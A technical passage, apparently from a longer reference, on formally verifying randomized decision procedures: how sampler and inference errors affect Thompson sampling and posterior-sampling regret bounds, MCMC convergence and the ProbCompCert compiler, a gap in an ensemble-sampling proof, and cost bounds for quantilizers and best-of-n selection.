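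This program can be verified in pGCL. For an arm a, let X be the share of all orders of the remaining cards in which a is the first arm to get the cards it needs. The average of X after one more card equals X before it, so X satisfies the equation for the loop. The number of passes is at most the total number of failures plus one, because if every arm had received only as many cards as it has failures, the next card would decide the race. The pre-expectation at the start is therefore the initial value of X, which equals α(a, h) by the argument about uniform draws. Although that argument uses real numbers, the program does not. Its only random step is a uniform choice among finitely many cards, and Zar, SampCert and the Fast Dice Roller all provide verified samplers for that.

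Decisions take longer as the data grows. After 10,000 rounds with a failure rate of 40%, a single decision can take about 4,000 cards, and the whole run about 20 million. A run of a million rounds could take 200 billion. Memory use stays small because the program stores only a few counts for each arm, and no number in the program exceeds the number of rounds plus the number of arms.

The method also needs Beta priors with whole-number parameters. Richer models often have no exact posterior to sample from, so they need approximate inference.

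Another option is to change the algorithm so that it draws no real numbers. *MINTS* (Wang, 2026) places the prior directly on which arm is best. It weights each arm by its prior probability times the highest likelihood that the data can have if that arm is best, then uses these weights to draw an arm from a finite list. Wang proves regret bounds of order √(KT ln K) for the basic bandit, so the change loses little in theory. The weights are still real numbers and contain exponentials, so the code has to round them. But bounding the rounding error of a formula is more routine than finding the output distribution of a Beta sampler.

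### How much error the regret can absorb

Suppose that after every history the code's action probabilities have an additive error of at most e. To compare its regret with that of exact Thompson sampling, run both agents on arms with the same success probabilities and couple their choices. While their histories agree, the two agents choose different arms with probability at most e per round, and the coupling gives them the same reward when they choose the same arm. Over T rounds, their histories ever differ with probability at most Te. If they do, the code loses at most 1 per round, or T in total. The code's expected regret is therefore at most

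T·Te = T²e

higher than the exact agent's. A round-by-round count roughly halves this, since a difference that first appears late has few rounds left to cause losses.

For T = 10,000 and e = 10⁻⁹, the extra regret is at most 0.1. For e = 0.001, the formula gives a bound of 100,000, which is useless because regret over 10,000 rounds can't exceed 10,000.

For Bayesian regret, adapting Russo and Van Roy's proof gives a much better bound than the coupling argument. The proof uses probability matching only to show that U(A) and U(A*) have the same average. Their U lies between 0 and 1, so with inexact code the two averages differ by at most e. The rest of the proof works for any sequence of actions, so the code's Bayesian regret is at most the original bound plus Te. With two arms, 10,000 rounds and e = 0.001, the bound rises only from 4,285 to 4,295. Each round's error counts only once because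 the code approximately matches the posterior whatever the history, whereas the coupling argument counts everything that may follow a wrong action. Lean Machine Learning's *Practical Algorithms* sketches a similar plan for its bandit library, in which regret proofs would allow for an error in every arithmetic operation.

The better result holds on average over the prior, but not necessarily for every individual bandit. Suppose one arm fails nine times in a row and the other is known to succeed half the time. The first arm is then best with posterior probability 2⁻¹⁰, just under 0.001. Code with e = 0.001 may round this probability down to zero and never try the arm again. If the arm's true success probability is 0.6, the code loses 0.1 in expected reward in every later round, while the exact agent would return to the arm after about 1,000 rounds on average. The regret of such code grows in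 proportion to T, so the logarithmic bound of Kaufmann and colleagues fails. A multiplicative limit on how far the code's probabilities may fall below the specified ones would rule this out.

The ratio also matters to people who analyze the data later. *Generator-Mediated Bandits* (Brooks, Durham and colleagues, 2025) applies Thompson sampling to health messages written by a language model. The agent chooses a prompt, the model writes the message, and the recipient's behavior supplies the reward. Brooks and colleagues note that causal analysis of such a study may need the probability of each action, and they propose estimating it by repeatedly sampling from the posterior. A common method weights each outcome by one over this probability. If the recorded probability is 0.01 but the code took the action with probability 0.03, the additive error is only 0.02, but the method gives those outcomes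 three times the weight they should have.

### Faults in the design

Code that implements Thompson sampling exactly can still perform badly if the prior is wrong. *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues, 2021) shows that a prior with an additive error of ε lowers Thompson sampling's expected reward by at most 2T²ε when the arms' mean rewards lie between 0 and 1. This resembles the coupling bound for faulty code. The paper also proves that the factor T² is unavoidable for the worst priors.

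Russo and Van Roy give a multiplicative bound. If the true prior's density is at most k times the assumed density everywhere, the Bayesian regret is at most k times what it would be if the assumed prior were right. Suppose the agent assumes uniform priors for two arms, but their success probabilities are actually uniformly distributed between 0.4 and 0.6. The additive error is 0.96, so the bound of Simchowitz and colleagues is useless. The multiplicative bound has k = 25, which is large but doesn't grow with the number of rounds.

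The uniform prior can be a poor choice when an action combines many items. *On the Suboptimality of Thompson Sampling in High Dimensions* (2021) studies agents that pick a set of items and see each item's result. With yes-or-no results and uniform priors, the regret can grow exponentially with the dimension. In a simplified case, an agent chooses between two sets of ten items. It knows from long experience that the first set brings 9 successes on average, but it has never tried the second, which would bring 9.5. Ten uniform draws add up to more than 9 with probability 1/10!, so exact Thompson sampling tries the second set about once in 3.6 million rounds. The agent samples correctly from its prior, but independent uniform priors make such a good set extremely improbable.

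Thompson sampling can also fail because of the way it chooses actions. In bandit convex optimization, an action is a point in a d-dimensional region, such as the settings of d dials. An unknown convex (bowl-shaped) function gives the loss at each point, and the agent observes only a noisy loss at the point it chose. *Bandit Convex Optimization* (2015) used a modified form of Thompson sampling to analyze the one-dimensional problem, and left open whether the ordinary form would do as well. Bakhtiari, Lattimore and Szepesvári (2025) proved in *Thompson Sampling for Bandit Convex Optimisation* that it does, with Bayesian regret over n rounds that grows like √n, apart from logarithmic factors. They also proved that Thompson sampling "can fail catastrophically" in high dimensions.

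Thompson sampling only takes actions that are optimal under some hypothesis it considers possible, so it ignores an action that would be very informative but is never the best. Suppose a prize lies behind one of 1,000 doors, and the agent can use one round to read a map that shows which one. Thompson sampling never reads the map, because doing so never wins the prize. It opens about 500 wrong doors on average, even though it makes every choice with exactly the specified probability. This is consistent with Russo and Van Roy's bound, which grows with the number of actions.

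The doors problem is not convex, but something similar can happen with convex losses if the best point for one candidate function reveals nothing about the other candidates. In *Thompson Sampling for Non-Monotone Convex Ridge Bandits*, Li (2026) shows that such sets of candidates stay small when the loss depends only on one weighted sum of the dials. In ten dimensions, such a set has at most 351 members. Li concludes that Thompson sampling with the exact posterior has Bayesian regret of order d^4.5·√n for these losses, again ignoring logarithmic factors. Bakhtiari and colleagues had proved a bound of order d^2.5·√n for the case where the loss never falls as the weighted sum rises.

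Several points can be equally good for such a loss, so the result also depends on how the code breaks ties. Li's theorem covers any tie-breaking rule fixed in advance but not one that depends on the history, so a verifier must also check this condition. The constants are so large that, in two dimensions and for a region of diameter 1, the explicit bound exceeds the trivial bound of n until about 4 × 10¹⁷ rounds. General convex losses are learnable, with a best known regret bound of order d^1.5·√n, but an agent for that setting needs a different algorithm because a more accurate sampler would not fix the failure.

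## Posterior sampling when the posterior can only be approximated

In a bandit problem, an action affects only the current reward. In most tasks it also affects the next state, so the agent has to plan ahead. Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning extends Thompson sampling to such tasks. The environment has S states and A actions, and the agent doesn't know how the probabilities of the next state and the reward depend on the current state and action. For each episode of τ steps, the agent draws one model of the environment from its posterior, follows that model's best policy, and then updates the posterior.

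In *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, Osband, Russo and Van Roy prove that, for rewards between 0 and 1 and any prior, the Bayesian regret after T steps is at most of order

τS·√(AT ln(SAT)).

The regret of an episode compares the agent's policy with the best policy, which the agent doesn't know. But as in the bandit proof, the drawn model and the true environment have the same distribution given the history, so the agent's policy has the same average value in the drawn model as the best policy has in the true environment. The regret therefore equals, on average, the value of the agent's policy in the drawn model minus its value in the true environment. This difference shrinks as the agent collects data on the policy.

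Suppose the code draws its models with an additive error of at most e. An episode's value lies between 0 and τ, so the two averages differ by at most τe. The proof uses the equality of distributions again to bound the chance of drawing an implausible model, which adds another τe. Over T/τ episodes, the regret bound rises by at most 2Te.

Leike and colleagues' theorem covers far more general environments, in which the next observation may depend on the whole history. Their agent draws an environment from a countable list, follows that environment's best policy for long enough to cover nearly all of the discounted future, and then draws again. If the agent can recover from mistakes with ever smaller losses and the discounting meets some mild conditions, its regret grows more slowly than T, though the rate is unknown. If the agent cannot recover in this way, the result does not protect it from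 traps. An agent in a trap where all actions are equally bad counts as optimal, and Leike and colleagues point out that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap in case it contains a hidden reward.

No fixed additive tolerance is safe for this theorem. The proof relies on the agent drawing each environment with its posterior probability, and the true environment's probability may stay below any tolerance chosen in advance. The code could then stay within the tolerance and never draw the true environment.

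### Sampling from ratios

Bayes' rule divides the prior times the likelihood by the sum of that product over all hypotheses. For a model with 20 parameters and a grid of 100 values for each, this sum has 10⁴⁰ terms. Zar's exact samplers avoid the sum, but the number of attempts they need grows rapidly with the amount of data. The ratio between two hypotheses' posterior probabilities is much easier to compute because the sum cancels.

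Markov chain Monte Carlo needs only such ratios. Its standard form is the subject of *The Metropolis-Hastings algorithm* (2015). The program holds a current hypothesis x and proposes another one, y, for example by adding noise to x. If proposals from x to y and from y to x are equally likely, the program accepts y with probability π(y)/π(x), or 1 if that is smaller, where π is the posterior. Otherwise it stays at x. After many steps, it returns the current hypothesis as its sample. Let Q(x, y) be the probability of proposing y from x, and α(x, y) the probability of accepting it. The acceptance rule ensures that

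π(x)·Q(x, y)·α(x, y) = π(y)·Q(y, x)·α(y, x).

*Approximations in Probabilistic Programs* (2019) calls this condition by its usual name, detailed balance. Detailed balance makes the posterior stationary, meaning that if the current hypothesis follows the posterior, so does the next one.

A Markov chain can have the posterior as its stationary distribution without converging to it. For example, a chain that switches between two states at every step has a uniform stationary distribution, but returns to its starting state after every even number of steps. *Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2018) also describes a chain that has a uniform stationary distribution but fails to converge from one starting state. Nor does having a stationary distribution make a chain irreducible, meaning that it can get from any state to any other. Every distribution is stationary for a chain that never moves.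 *The Metropolis-Hastings algorithm* incorrectly states that a chain with a stationary distribution is automatically irreducible.

### What the Stan compiler proves

Stan is a widely used language for Bayesian models, and its compiler produces Markov chain samplers. *Verified Density Compilation for a Probabilistic Programming Language* (Tassarotti and Tristan, 2023) presents ProbCompCert, a partly verified compiler for a subset of Stan. Each compiled sampler has three parts: a density function that computes the logarithm of prior times likelihood, a generator of proposals, and a loop that accepts or rejects them. The Coq proof concerns the density function.

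It covers three steps of the compilation. One replaces statements such as "mu ~ uniform(0,1)", which look like random draws, with code that adds a log density to a running total. Another drops constants from this total, which is safe because the loop uses only differences between totals.

The remaining step removes limits on parameters, so the proposal generator can produce any real number. For a coin's probability of heads mu, the compiler can run the chain on an unbounded real number u and set mu = 1/(1 + e^(−u)). This transformation stretches some parts of the range more than others, so the compiler must multiply the density by mu·(1 − mu) to compensate. With a uniform prior and three heads in ten tosses, the correct posterior is Beta(4, 8), with mean 0.333. Without the correction, the chain would target Beta(3, 7), with mean 0.3.

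Two of these steps change the numbers the density function returns, so an ordinary compiler proof, which shows that outputs stay the same, would fail. Tassarotti and Tristan instead prove that each step preserves the posterior probability of every box-shaped set of parameter values. While working on the proof, they found that Stan's manual described two kinds of statement as equivalent, although they are equivalent only under certain conditions.

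Such errors are hard to notice. Stan versions 2.10 to 2.13 had a bug that slightly biased the estimates of almost every program, and nobody noticed for more than six months. Users rarely know the true posterior, and if the results look wrong, they can't easily tell a bug from a chain that has not run long enough.

Tassarotti and Tristan did not verify the proposal generator, the loop or the other steps between Stan and the C-like language that CompCert compiles. They also assume as axioms that floating-point numbers correspond one to one with real numbers and that arithmetic on them is exact, so the proof doesn't rule out rounding errors. These axioms are false, since there are only finitely many floating-point numbers, and false axioms can be used to prove anything. Tassarotti and Tristan therefore keep them in a separate module and use them only where a step needs exact arithmetic.

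### How long the chain must run

Even with perfect arithmetic and a verified loop, a proof about an agent would need one more fact. For a tolerance e, there must be a number of steps k such that, for every starting state and every set H of hypotheses,

|Pr[state after k steps is in H] − π(H)| ≤ e.

This bounds the additive error of the sample. Because the posterior changes with the data, the agent needs such a k after every history.

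Suppose there are two hypotheses, A with posterior probability 0.8 and B with 0.2, and the program always proposes a switch. It accepts every switch from B to A, and a switch from A to B with probability 0.2/0.8 = 1/4. If p is the current probability of being at A, the next one is

3/4·p + (1 − p) = 1 − p/4.

This equals p when p is 0.8, and each step divides the distance from 0.8 by four. The additive error k steps after starting from B is therefore 0.8·4⁻ᵏ.

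If the program proposes a switch only once in 1,000 steps on average, the acceptance rule and the stationary distribution stay the same, but each step multiplies the error by 0.99875.

| Starting from B | Always proposes a switch | Proposes a switch with probability 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Error after 10 steps | 0.0000008 | 0.79 |
| Error after 100 steps | 5 × 10⁻⁶¹ | 0.71 |
| Steps for an error below one in a million | 10 | about 10,900 |

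After 100 steps, the slow sampler still returns B with probability 0.91 instead of 0.2. The two samplers use the same density, so a proof about the density function cannot distinguish them.

Realistic models can be much worse. ProbCompCert's generator adds a normally distributed number with standard deviation 1 to each parameter. If the posterior has two equal bell-shaped peaks of width 1, 20 apart, the density halfway between them is less than 10⁻²¹ of its value at the peaks. The chain will practically never cross, so the error stays near 0.5, while the samples look like a good sample from a single peak. Any fixed number of steps is too few if the peaks are far enough apart, so no k works for all Stan models.

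Steps of fixed size also work poorly when the posterior is narrow. If the posterior is normal with a standard deviation of 0.01, which is typical after 10,000 observations with unit noise, the chain accepts about 1.3% of proposals. With five such parameters, it accepts about one in a billion. A learning agent's posterior usually narrows over time, so a number of steps that was enough early on may be too few later.

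For continuous parameters, the multiplicative error is infinite for every k. A chain that starts at a fixed point has a small but positive probability of rejecting every proposal and returning that point, whereas the posterior gives any single point probability zero. The multiplicative error for the agent's actions can still be finite, because many hypotheses lead to the same action. If an action has posterior probability q and the additive error is e, the code takes it at most 1 + e/q times as often as it should.

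### Convergence proofs in Lean

*Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* uses a simple coupling argument to prove convergence for chains with finitely many states. The chain runs alongside a copy that starts from the posterior. If the next-step distributions from any two states overlap by at least c, a coupling makes the two chains meet with probability at least c at each step, and they stay together afterwards. The additive error after k steps is then at most (1 − c)ᵏ. In the fast two-state chain, the next state is A with probability 3/4 from A and 1 from B, so the overlap is 3/4 and the bound is 4⁻ᵏ.

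*RL Theory in Lean*, an entry in Reservoir, the index of Lean packages, describes a machine-checked proof of this kind. It shows that the error shrinks geometrically for every finite chain that is irreducible and aperiodic. The proof first shows that the distributions overlap after enough steps. The number of steps depends on the chain, and anyone applying the theorem to an agent still has to find it explicitly. Reservoir also lists *MCMC* (2025), a package for Markov chain Monte Carlo whose latest listed version dates from January 2026.

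More recent work covers samplers closer to those used in practice. The Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm proposes a step in the direction of increasing log density, plus random noise, then accepts or rejects it as usual. *A spectral gap for Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm with a uniformly randomized step* (2026) bounds this sampler's spectral gap g, which measures how quickly the chain's distribution stops depending on its starting point. The result applies to posteriors with a single, sufficiently curved peak and a smooth log density. Lean has checked all the stated results except four lemmas in an appendix.

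To get from a spectral gap to the required bound, suppose that the chain stays put with probability 1/2 at every step, which prevents it from oscillating. Suppose also that the density of its starting distribution is at most M times the posterior everywhere. By a standard inequality, the additive error after k steps is at most

½·√(M − 1)·(1 − g)ᵏ.

With g = 0.01, bringing the error below one in a million takes about 1,650 steps when M = 1,000 and about 2,000 when M = 1,000,000. A rough multiplicative bound at the start is therefore enough to get a very good additive bound after sufficiently many steps.

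*Metropolized backward sampling for conditional sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) has formal proofs of its results on a different type of sampler. An AI model wrote them in Lean. It had the paper's own proofs as input but departed from them in five steps. It also formalized three older results that the paper relies on, one from 1956, which suggests that missing background theory is becoming less of an obstacle. But like the bandit theorems in Lean, these results don't cover floating-point code.

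### What inference error does to the agent

A small error that never shrinks can ruin Thompson sampling. Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke (2019), in *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference*, analyze this using α-divergence, a family of measures of the difference between two distributions. Two members are enough to see what goes wrong. Let p be the posterior probability that each arm is best and q the probability with which the code takes it. Then

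D₁ = Σ p·ln(p/q) and D₀ = Σ q·ln(q/p).

Suppose an arm is best with posterior probability one in a million, but the code takes it 10% of the time. Then D₀ is 1.06 and D₁ is 0.105. As the posterior probability falls further, D₀ grows without limit but D₁ stays at 0.105. A constant bound on D₁ therefore allows the code to take a bad arm 10% of the time forever, so the regret grows in proportion to T. A constant bound on the additive error, which is also about 0.1 here, has the same problem.

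D₀ can be small even when the code has the opposite fault. If the best arm has a posterior probability of 0.001 and the code never takes it, D₀ is only 0.001, while D₁ is infinite. Phan and colleagues show that the agent may then never discover its mistake if the other arm's results give no information about the difference between the two. The code with a small additive error described earlier failed in the same way, by never returning to an unlucky arm.

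Phan and colleagues illustrate both faults with two arms whose mean rewards are 0.6 and 0.5, and a prior that favors the worse arm. Multiplying the posterior's standard deviation by 4.5 made the agent explore too much, and multiplying it by 0.3 made it settle on the worse arm. Over 100 rounds, both changes led to more regret than exact Thompson sampling.

If D₀ is bounded, occasional random choices can remedy too little exploration. In round t, the agent takes a random arm with a probability such as 1/t, or about 14 times in a million rounds. Under standard assumptions about the prior and the rewards, the posterior then concentrates on the best arm, and the bound on D₀ forces the code to do the same. Phan and colleagues prove that the regret grows more slowly than T, even if the bound on D₀ is a large constant. No such remedy exists for a bound on D₁, because the code can keep taking the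 bad arm after the posterior has ruled it out.

No remedy is needed if, for some fixed k, the code always takes each arm with between 1/k and k times the posterior probability that the arm is best. The proof uses a lemma by Russo that Phan and colleagues use. Suppose the agent's probabilities of taking some arm had a finite sum over all rounds. By the lemma, the posterior probability that this arm is best would stay above some positive number. The code would then take the arm with at least 1/k of that probability in every round, so the sum would be infinite, a contradiction. The agent therefore keeps trying every arm, and the lemma shows that the posterior concentrates on the best one. Since the code takes every other arm with at most k times its posterior probability, the probability that it takes a bad arm falls to zero.

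With an additive bound, the error has to shrink over time. If it is at most 1/t in round t, the Bayesian regret on a bandit rises by at most the sum of these errors, which is about 14 over a million rounds. This can take little computation, since a chain as fast as the first two-state example needs only ten steps even in the millionth round. The hard part is proving that the chain stays fast as the posterior changes.

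### Langevin methods without a posterior sample

Earlier Langevin versions of Thompson sampling run a new chain in every round. A 2020 method by Mazumdar and colleagues starts each chain where the previous one stopped, so the number of steps per round can stay constant. But its proof must bound the sampling error for a different posterior in each round, and the program must store all past rewards.

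Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Langevin Thompson Sampling from A Stochastic Approximation Perspective*, avoid both. Their agent keeps one estimate θ for each arm. After the n-th reward X from an arm, it makes a single update,

θ ← θ + hₙ·(slope of ln p(X | θ)) + noise,

where the step size hₙ and the noise shrink in proportion to 1/n. If rewards are normally distributed with variance 1 and hₙ = 1/n, the estimate is simply the average of all rewards, each with some artificial noise added. To choose an arm, the agent draws a number for each from a normal distribution around its estimate, with a variance proportional to 1/n.

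Wang and colleagues prove a near-optimal regret bound of order √(KT), ignoring logarithmic factors, if the likelihood is smooth and has a single peak of a suitable shape. The memory requirement doesn't grow with T.

The main advantage for a verifier is that the agent never has to sample from the posterior. The regret theorem applies directly to the update rule and the normal draw, which fit in a few lines, so nobody has to prove that a chain has converged. Rounding and the sampler for the normal distribution still have to be checked. The theorem's assumptions exclude posteriors with several separate peaks.

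### A flawed proof for ensemble sampling

*Ensemble Sampling* (Lu and Van Roy, 2017) proposes another way to avoid long chains, meant for neural networks and other complex models. The agent maintains M models. Each starts from its own draw from the prior and learns from the observed rewards with its own artificial noise added. In each round, the agent picks one model at random and takes the best action under that model.

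Each model would be an exact posterior sample if the actions were fixed in advance and rewards depended linearly on the unknown parameters. But the models influence the actions, and the agent reuses the same models in every round, so its draws are no longer independent. With M models, the action probabilities are also multiples of 1/M. If there are 50 models, an action with a posterior probability of 0.001 is chosen with probability 0 or at least 0.02.

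In a test with a single artificial neuron, an ensemble of 50 models had orders of magnitude less regret than an agent that explores by occasionally taking random actions. Lu and Van Roy also gave a proof for linear rewards, in which they concluded that ensemble sampling loses at most ε times the reward range per round more than Thompson sampling, with a number of models that grows only logarithmically with T. Even so, the bound required about 79,000 models for a modest problem with ten actions, 10,000 rounds and ε = 0.1.

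The proof has a gap in its last lemma. The lemma couples each action of ensemble sampling with the action that Thompson sampling would take after the same history, then treats the total loss from these hypothetical actions as Thompson sampling's regret. But Thompson sampling run on its own would have collected different data. If the ensemble neglects an informative action, the posterior stays uncertain, and the hypothetical actions continue to incur losses after each of these histories, whereas Thompson sampling run on its own would have tried the informative action and reduced the uncertainty.

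The coupling bound on regret for bandits avoids this mistake by counting every round after the first disagreement as lost, which is why it has a factor of T². In a relational proof, the loop invariant would have to state that both agents have the same history, so the proof would fail the first time their actions differed. The gap in the Dilithium proof was similar because an intermediate process there also left different data behind.

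*Ensemble sampling for linear bandits* (2023) reports that Lu and Van Roy confirmed the flaw in an updated version of their paper. *An Analysis of Ensemble Sampling* (2022) gave a new bound on the Bayesian regret, which is the bound for exact Thompson sampling plus a term for the mismatch between the ensemble and the posterior. The ensemble needs about KT/d models to keep that term from dominating, where K is the number of actions, T the number of rounds and d the number of parameters. With 100 actions, 10,000 rounds and ten parameters, that is 100,000 models. *Ensemble sampling for linear bandits* remarks that growing the ensemble in proportion to T largely defeats its purpose.

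That paper instead proves a regret bound of order d^2.5·√T, up to logarithmic factors, with only about d·ln T models. *Linear Ensemble Sampling with Smaller Ensembles* (2026) improves the bound to order d·√(T ln K), again up to logarithmic factors. Its proof shows that, with high probability, at least a tenth of the models are sufficiently optimistic about the best action in every round, and it doesn't require the ensemble to resemble the posterior. A model chosen at random is then optimistic with probability at least 1/10. The rules of pGCL can directly establish this kind of lower bound on a single probability.

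## Quantilizers: choosing at random from the better actions

A quantilizer uses randomness to limit the harm from a flawed utility function, whereas Thompson sampling and posterior sampling use it to learn. A maximizer searches for the action with the highest utility. If the utility function leaves out something important, the maximizer may choose an action that scores well only because of the omission. A quantilizer also favors actions with high utility, but its probability of taking any given action is at most a fixed multiple of that action's probability under a base distribution, which might describe what people do in the same situation.

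### The cost bound

Let D(a) be the base probability of action a and U(a) its utility, and let q be a number above 0 and at most 1. The quantilizer takes actions in order from highest to lowest utility until their base probabilities reach or exceed q in total. It then picks one of these actions at random, choosing action a with probability D(a)/q. If the total exceeds q, the last action gets only the probability left over from the others.

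Suppose an agent has four plans and q is 0.1.

| Plan | Utility | Base probability | Quantilizer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exotic | 100 | 0.000001 | 0.00001 |
| Strong | 10 | 0.04 | 0.4 |
| Good | 8 | 0.1 | 0.59999 |
| Ordinary | 5 | 0.859999 | 0 |

A maximizer always takes the exotic plan. Suppose this plan does a million units of harm that the utility function doesn't count, and the other plans do none. The expected harm is then 1,000,000 for the maximizer, 1 for the base distribution and 10 for the quantilizer. The quantilizer's expected utility is 8.8, compared with 5.5 for the base distribution.

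The general bound takes one line to prove. Write Q(a) for the quantilizer's probability of action a, which is never above D(a)/q. For every cost C that is never negative,

Σ Q(a)·C(a) ≤ Σ (D(a)/q)·C(a) = (1/q)·Σ D(a)·C(a).

The designer needs to know nothing about C except its sign. Taylor proved this bound in 2016, and also that no other distribution with the same guarantee has higher expected utility. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates and re-proves both theorems.

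The optimality theorem also has a short proof. Let P be another distribution whose expected cost is at most 1/q times the base distribution's for every C. If C is 1 for a single action a and 0 for all others, the guarantee becomes P(a) ≤ D(a)/q. Let t be the utility at the cutoff, and consider the product

(Q(a) − P(a))·(U(a) − t).

Above the cutoff, Q(a) is at its limit, so neither factor is negative. Below the cutoff, Q(a) is 0, so neither factor is positive. At the cutoff the product is 0, so the products sum to at least 0. Since Q and P both sum to 1, the terms with t cancel, and expected utility is at least as high under Q as under P.

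The theorems do not say which q to choose. If utility and hidden harm have the same units, and the base distribution's expected harm is k, the quantilizer guarantees an expected total of at least its expected utility minus k/q. In the example, k is 1. With q = 0.1 the guarantee is 8.8 − 10, or −1.2, while imitating the base distribution (q = 1) guarantees 5.5 − 1, or 4.5. No other q does better than imitation here. If the exotic plan did only a tenth as much harm, the best choice would be q = 0.14, with a guarantee of 7.9 against 5.4 for imitation. So a quantilizer is worth using only if utility rises quickly enough among the top actions to outweigh the extra risk.

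### The guarantee as a specification

A distribution P satisfies the cost bound for every non-negative cost exactly when P(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action a. The two proofs above cover both directions. The interpretation of this equivalence as a pGCL specification, given next, is original to this reference, and no proof assistant has checked it.

Let base be a program that draws an action from D, and let agent be any program without demonic choice that always terminates. The guarantee is

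wp(agent, F) ≤ (1/q)·wp(base, F)

for every post-expectation F. The requirement of termination matters because a program that never stops has a weakest pre-expectation of 0 and would satisfy the inequality without ever acting.

This inequality limits averages from above, whereas refinement limits them from below, so agent does not refine base. But the distributions that satisfy the inequality form a convex set, and a demonic program can describe that set. Take the three-action agent's specification as the base distribution, with probabilities of 0.90 for advancing, 0.09 for waiting and 0.01 for reversing. For q = 0.5, the program is

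```
advance @ 0.80  |  (advance ⊓ wait) @ 0.18  |  (advance ⊓ reverse) @ 0.02
```

The agent may wait with probability at most 0.18 and reverse with probability at most 0.02. The limit for advancing is 1.8, which excludes nothing. The earlier faulty code, which reverses with probability 0.03, does not refine this program, but it would refine the corresponding one for q = 1/3.

With finitely many actions, the set consists of the q-quantilizers for all rankings of the actions, together with their mixtures. At each corner of the set, at most one action has a probability strictly between zero and its maximum, and any such distribution is the quantilizer for some ranking. The specification is therefore a demonic choice among quantilizers, so an implementer may use any utility function.

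This makes the cost bound much easier to verify than an exact distribution. Code that computes utilities wrongly may choose badly, but it still satisfies the bound if it keeps each action's probability within its limit. Tied utilities don't affect the bound either. Carey orders tied actions arbitrarily, while *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) divides the probability at the cutoff among them in proportion to their base probabilities. Both methods stay within the limits.

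The specification rules out most deterministic agents. An agent that always takes the same action satisfies it only if that action's base probability is at least q. Carey points out that this excludes a common way of combining imitation with optimization, taking the action with the highest weighted sum of the two objectives. If the actions form a continuum, each action has base probability 0, and the possible harm from such an agent has no limit.

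### What sampler error does to the bound

Suppose that a disaster has a probability of one in a million under the base distribution. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer's probability of disaster is at most one in 100,000. If the code has an additive error of one in 10,000 against the exact quantilizer, the limit rises to

0.00001 + 0.0001 = 0.00011,

which is eleven times as high. A multiplicative error of 1.01 raises it only to 0.0000101.

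The additive error here would have to be below one in a million, the base probability of the disaster, to keep the limit within 10% of its intended value. Designers rarely know that probability, so they can't choose a safe additive tolerance in advance.

An error in the base sampler does more damage than one in the final draw, because selection amplifies it. If an error raises the disaster's base probability from 0.000001 to 0.000101, quantilizing with q = 0.1 limits the disaster's probability to ten times 0.000101, or about one in 1,000, which is 101 times the intended limit. If a fault occasionally produces actions whose intended base probability is 0, as floating-point faults do in some samplers, no finite multiple of the intended base probability limits how likely those actions are.

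Relational logic can express the requirement as an approximate judgment with k = 1/q and δ = 0, taking agent as the first program and base as the second. Pure differential privacy uses the same inequality, with the output distribution on a neighboring database in place of the base distribution. Code that takes an action too rarely can lose utility but does not break the cost bound.

A designer can also leave room for errors in the code's probabilities by aiming for a slightly larger q than the specification's. If the code aims for q = 0.1001 and its probabilities exceed the intended ones by a factor of at most 1.001, the total factor is at most 1.001/0.1001, which is exactly 10. The code then refines the specification for q = 0.1 without being an exact quantilizer for any q.

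### Finding the cutoff

An exact quantilizer needs the utility at the cutoff. If the base distribution is a language model or another complicated sampler, nobody can calculate this value, so the code has to estimate it. The code can then draw from the base distribution until an action reaches the estimated cutoff. The factor in the cost bound is one over the true probability that an action drawn from the base distribution reaches this estimate. If the estimate is so high that only one action in 1,000 reaches it, the factor is 1,000 instead of 10.

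A cutoff from a large trial is safe on average. If the code makes 1,000 trial draws and uses the 100th-highest utility as the cutoff, the average factor is at most 1,000/99, or about 10.1. But if it makes ten trial draws and then keeps drawing until an action beats the best of them, the average factor is infinite, because the best trial action is sometimes so good that almost no other action beats it.

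### Best-of-n

Best-of-n sampling is a simpler program that avoids the cutoff. It draws n actions from the base distribution, scores each and returns the one with the highest score. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) describes it as one of the most widely used ways to improve a language model's answers without further training. The scores usually come from a reward model, a neural network trained to predict how highly people would rate an answer.

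The expected cost of best-of-n is at most n times that of the base distribution. Let a₁, …, aₙ be the draws. The program returns one of them, and no cost is negative, so the cost of the returned action is at most

C(a₁) + … + C(aₙ).

The expected value of each term is the base distribution's expected cost, so the expected value of the sum is n times that cost. Best-of-n therefore refines the specification for q = 1/n.

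This proof never mentions how the program selects an action. In the style of pGCL, it covers the program

```
for i from 1 to n do
    a[i] := draw from base
od;
choice := a[1] ⊓ a[2] ⊓ … ⊓ a[n]
```

where the demonic choice may depend on all n draws. For an upper bound on cost, the demonic choice counts as the largest of the n costs, which is at most their sum. Any scoring rule that returns one of the draws refines the last line, even if a faulty or malicious reward model produces the scores. A verifier can leave the reward model out of the trusted base for the cost bound, although it still determines how useful the chosen action is. The draws don't have to be independent either, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages whether or not its terms are related.

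Three conditions remain to be verified. Each draw must have the right distribution up to a multiplicative error, the program must make only n draws before it chooses, and it must return one of them unchanged. A seemingly harmless restart rule can violate these conditions. If the program discards all n answers and starts again whenever the best score is too low, the number of draws has no limit, and the factor can be far above n.

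Best-of-n is simpler than the exact quantilizer but gives up some utility. We can compare them by ranking each action by the share of base draws that score lower, assuming no ties. The exact quantilizer with q = 0.1 then has an average rank of 0.95, while the best of ten draws has an average rank of 10/11, or about 0.909.

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) proposes a method that closes most of this gap. It draws N actions and returns one at random from the best N/M of them, rounded up to a whole number. Averaged over that random choice, the cost of the returned action is at most M times the average cost of all N draws, so the factor in the bound is at most M however large N is.

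| Method | Draws | Factor in the cost bound | Average rank | Additive error against the exact quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact quantilizer, q = 0.1 | — | 10 | 0.950 | 0 |
| Best of 10 | 10 | 10 | 0.909 | 0.35 |
| Random choice from the top 10 of 100 | 100 | 10 | 0.946 | 0.12 |
| Random choice from the top 100 of 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.950 | 0.04 |

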